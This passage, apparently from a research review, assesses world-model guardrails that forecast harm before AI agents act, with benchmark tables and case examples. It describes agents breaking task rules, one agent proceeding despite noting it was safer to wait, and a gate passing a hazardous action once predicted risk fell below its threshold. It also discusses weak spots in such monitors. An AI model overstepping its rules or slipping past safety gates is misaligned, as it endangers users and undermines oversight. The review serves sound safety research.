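| Actor | Adherence, forecast | Adherence, trial run | Completion, forecast | Completion, trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
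| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Qwen and GLM did no better with real evidence about the action's effects than with a forecast, so poor forecasts of immediate effects were probably not what limited them. With real evidence, Gemini's adherence rose by ten points and it completed slightly more of its work. Better evidence about consequences can therefore make a large difference, but apparently only with some actors.

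A trial run covers only a single action, and the agents still broke rules later in the task. Wu and colleagues got better results by showing the observed effects of commands to the model that had to approve them, probably because the danger in their tasks came from single commands.

### Whether agents act on what they are told

When advice was optional, the actors consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. On household tasks, they consulted it in at most 16% of runs.

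The recorded reasoning shows how a forecast can give false reassurance. In one digital task, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked the predictor about filing it. The predictor found no private data in the report and gave a risk of zero. The agent then filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule on access to a neighbouring case.

Blocking an action didn't guarantee a better result. In one simulated task, a household agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended turning off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. The agent then proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The run failed both its safety check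 and its task.

Some agents noticed dangers without help. One turned off an electric fan before cleaning it because it expected to use liquid. Another, arranging a group reservation, noted that it would be safer to wait for the provider's answer, then went ahead without it. A forecast would have added little to what the second agent already knew.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of nine models that can read images. The tasks included grid puzzles, finding a way through rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions of the next state were always correct.

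Six of the nine models did worse on average with this tool than without it. GPT-5's success rate rose from 47% to 48% of tasks, and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. GPT-5 used the tool in only about a fifth of the tasks, whereas Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them and did eight percentage points worse. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every type of task.

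The agents often kept simulating without making progress. Runs with more simulations were less likely to succeed, although harder tasks may have led to both more simulations and more failures. On questions about images, where a video model supplied the simulations, agents also tended to test only the answer they already favoured. Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results. They measured task success, not safety, and models newer than GPT-5 may use simulations better. Still, their results make it less surprising that optional advice did so little in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

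### Trained and untrained predictors

The main limitation of the study by Zhao and colleagues is that its online tests used general models that were given instructions but no extra training in forecasting harm. The results therefore apply most directly to SafePred, which works in much the same way when a large general model writes its forecasts. They are weaker evidence about JANUS, SeerGuard and DreamGuard, whose developers trained their predictors specifically for the task.

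Training can greatly improve forecasts. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict a text-based environment's response to an action, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Predictor | Household game | Science game | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 64.7% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
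| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79.1% |

The fine-tuned model was much smaller than Claude, but it had learned from at least 40,000 recorded runs in each environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that training on recorded interactions can improve a language model's predictions of the effects of actions. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested on recordings included Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to model agent environments. The recall of its direct forecasts stayed comparatively stable when it predicted further ahead.

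The advantage was smaller in less predictable settings. Li and colleagues let agents plan whole tasks inside the fine-tuned model and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In the household game, the repeated runs succeeded 96% as often as runs done in the real environment from the start. In the shop, the figure was 67%, mainly because the model could not predict what a search would return. For an agent built on GPT-4o, the figure rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results. A guardrail for office work should therefore probably look up whatever facts it can, such as what a folder contains, and forecast only the rest.

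A predictor also needs training data from the kind of agent it will check. Li and colleagues first trained a model for the science game only on runs by GPT-4o. Plans that the weaker GPT-4o-mini made inside this model succeeded only about half as often as its ordinary runs. The ratio rose to 81% when the training data came from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. An attacked or malicious agent would behave even less like the agents in most training data.

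Li and colleagues' most relevant test concerned the shop's checkout, which an agent can't undo. Before paying, the agent simulated the purchase, and it went ahead only if the model predicted success. All seven agents bought the right product more often with this check. The improvement was usually a few percentage points, and more checks did not always help:

| Agent | No check | Up to 4 checks | Up to 50 checks |
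|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

This is good evidence for forecasting before a few irreversible actions, but weaker evidence for checking every step. Buying the wrong shirt is also a much milder failure than the harms a guardrail is meant to prevent.

A world model must recognise danger as well as predict accurately. When Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on how tasks unfold but not on risk labels, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 9.8% of harmful runs, compared with 34.8% for the full version. SeerGuard's developers had already found that, with phone screens, better forecasts alone did not make a better guard. Xiong and colleagues trained JANUS on simulated runs with dangers from users, the environment and the agent itself.

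Most of the evidence for trained guards, however, comes from their developers. None of them tested the effect of altering the forecasts while keeping the gate's verdict unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues did. Part of a trained guard's benefit could therefore also come from stopping the agent often.

### When the actor checks itself

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the actor and the predictor were usually the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful deletion in 10% of tasks, and its predictor misses 20% of harmful deletions overall. If their errors are independent, 2% of tasks end in a harmful deletion. If the predictor misses every case that the agent misunderstood, it prevents none of the deletions, and the figure stays at 10%.

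Zhao and colleagues checked this by keeping Qwen as the actor and using other models as the predictor. Each combination had its own baseline.

| Predictor for Qwen | Change in adherence, advice | Change in adherence, veto | Change in completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.4 | +8.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | −5.9 | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.8 | +3.7 | −2.5 |

The two other predictors both helped less than Qwen did. If shared errors had been the main problem, they should have helped more. This does not rule out shared errors, because the other models may have been worse predictors for these tasks, and models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar data. But it suggests that switching to another general model is not enough to make the veto reliable.

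The study also uses only two benchmarks. Both define safety through written rules or fixed conditions, and neither tests whether anyone suffers a loss weeks later. The digital tasks use mock services and harmless requests, so they don't show how well a predictor would work against an agent trying to get past it.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could decide between these views by giving the same actor the same tasks and changing only what controls the gate. The comparison would need five versions:

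- a gate that blocks actions at random
- a classifier trained on labelled runs, which gives a verdict without a forecast
- a general model with instructions to forecast harm
- a predictor trained on the same runs as the classifier
- a gate that receives the true later outcome, from a copy of the environment in which the researchers let the task continue

All five should block the same share of actions and allow the same number of revisions. Half the tasks should contain immediate dangers, and half should contain single actions whose harm appears much later, like deleting the only copy of the accounts. The researchers would measure both the damage and the work completed at the end of each task.

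If random blocking prevented nearly as much damage as the trained predictor, the benefit would come mostly from interrupting the agent. If the trained predictor beat the classifier on delayed harm but not on immediate harm, this would be strong evidence that forecasting helps. If agents and gates hardly did better even when given the true outcome, researchers should work on how they use the information before trying to improve the forecasts.

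The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. Detecting a fall in damaging runs from 20% to 15% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 900 runs of each version, and IS-Bench has only 161 scenarios.
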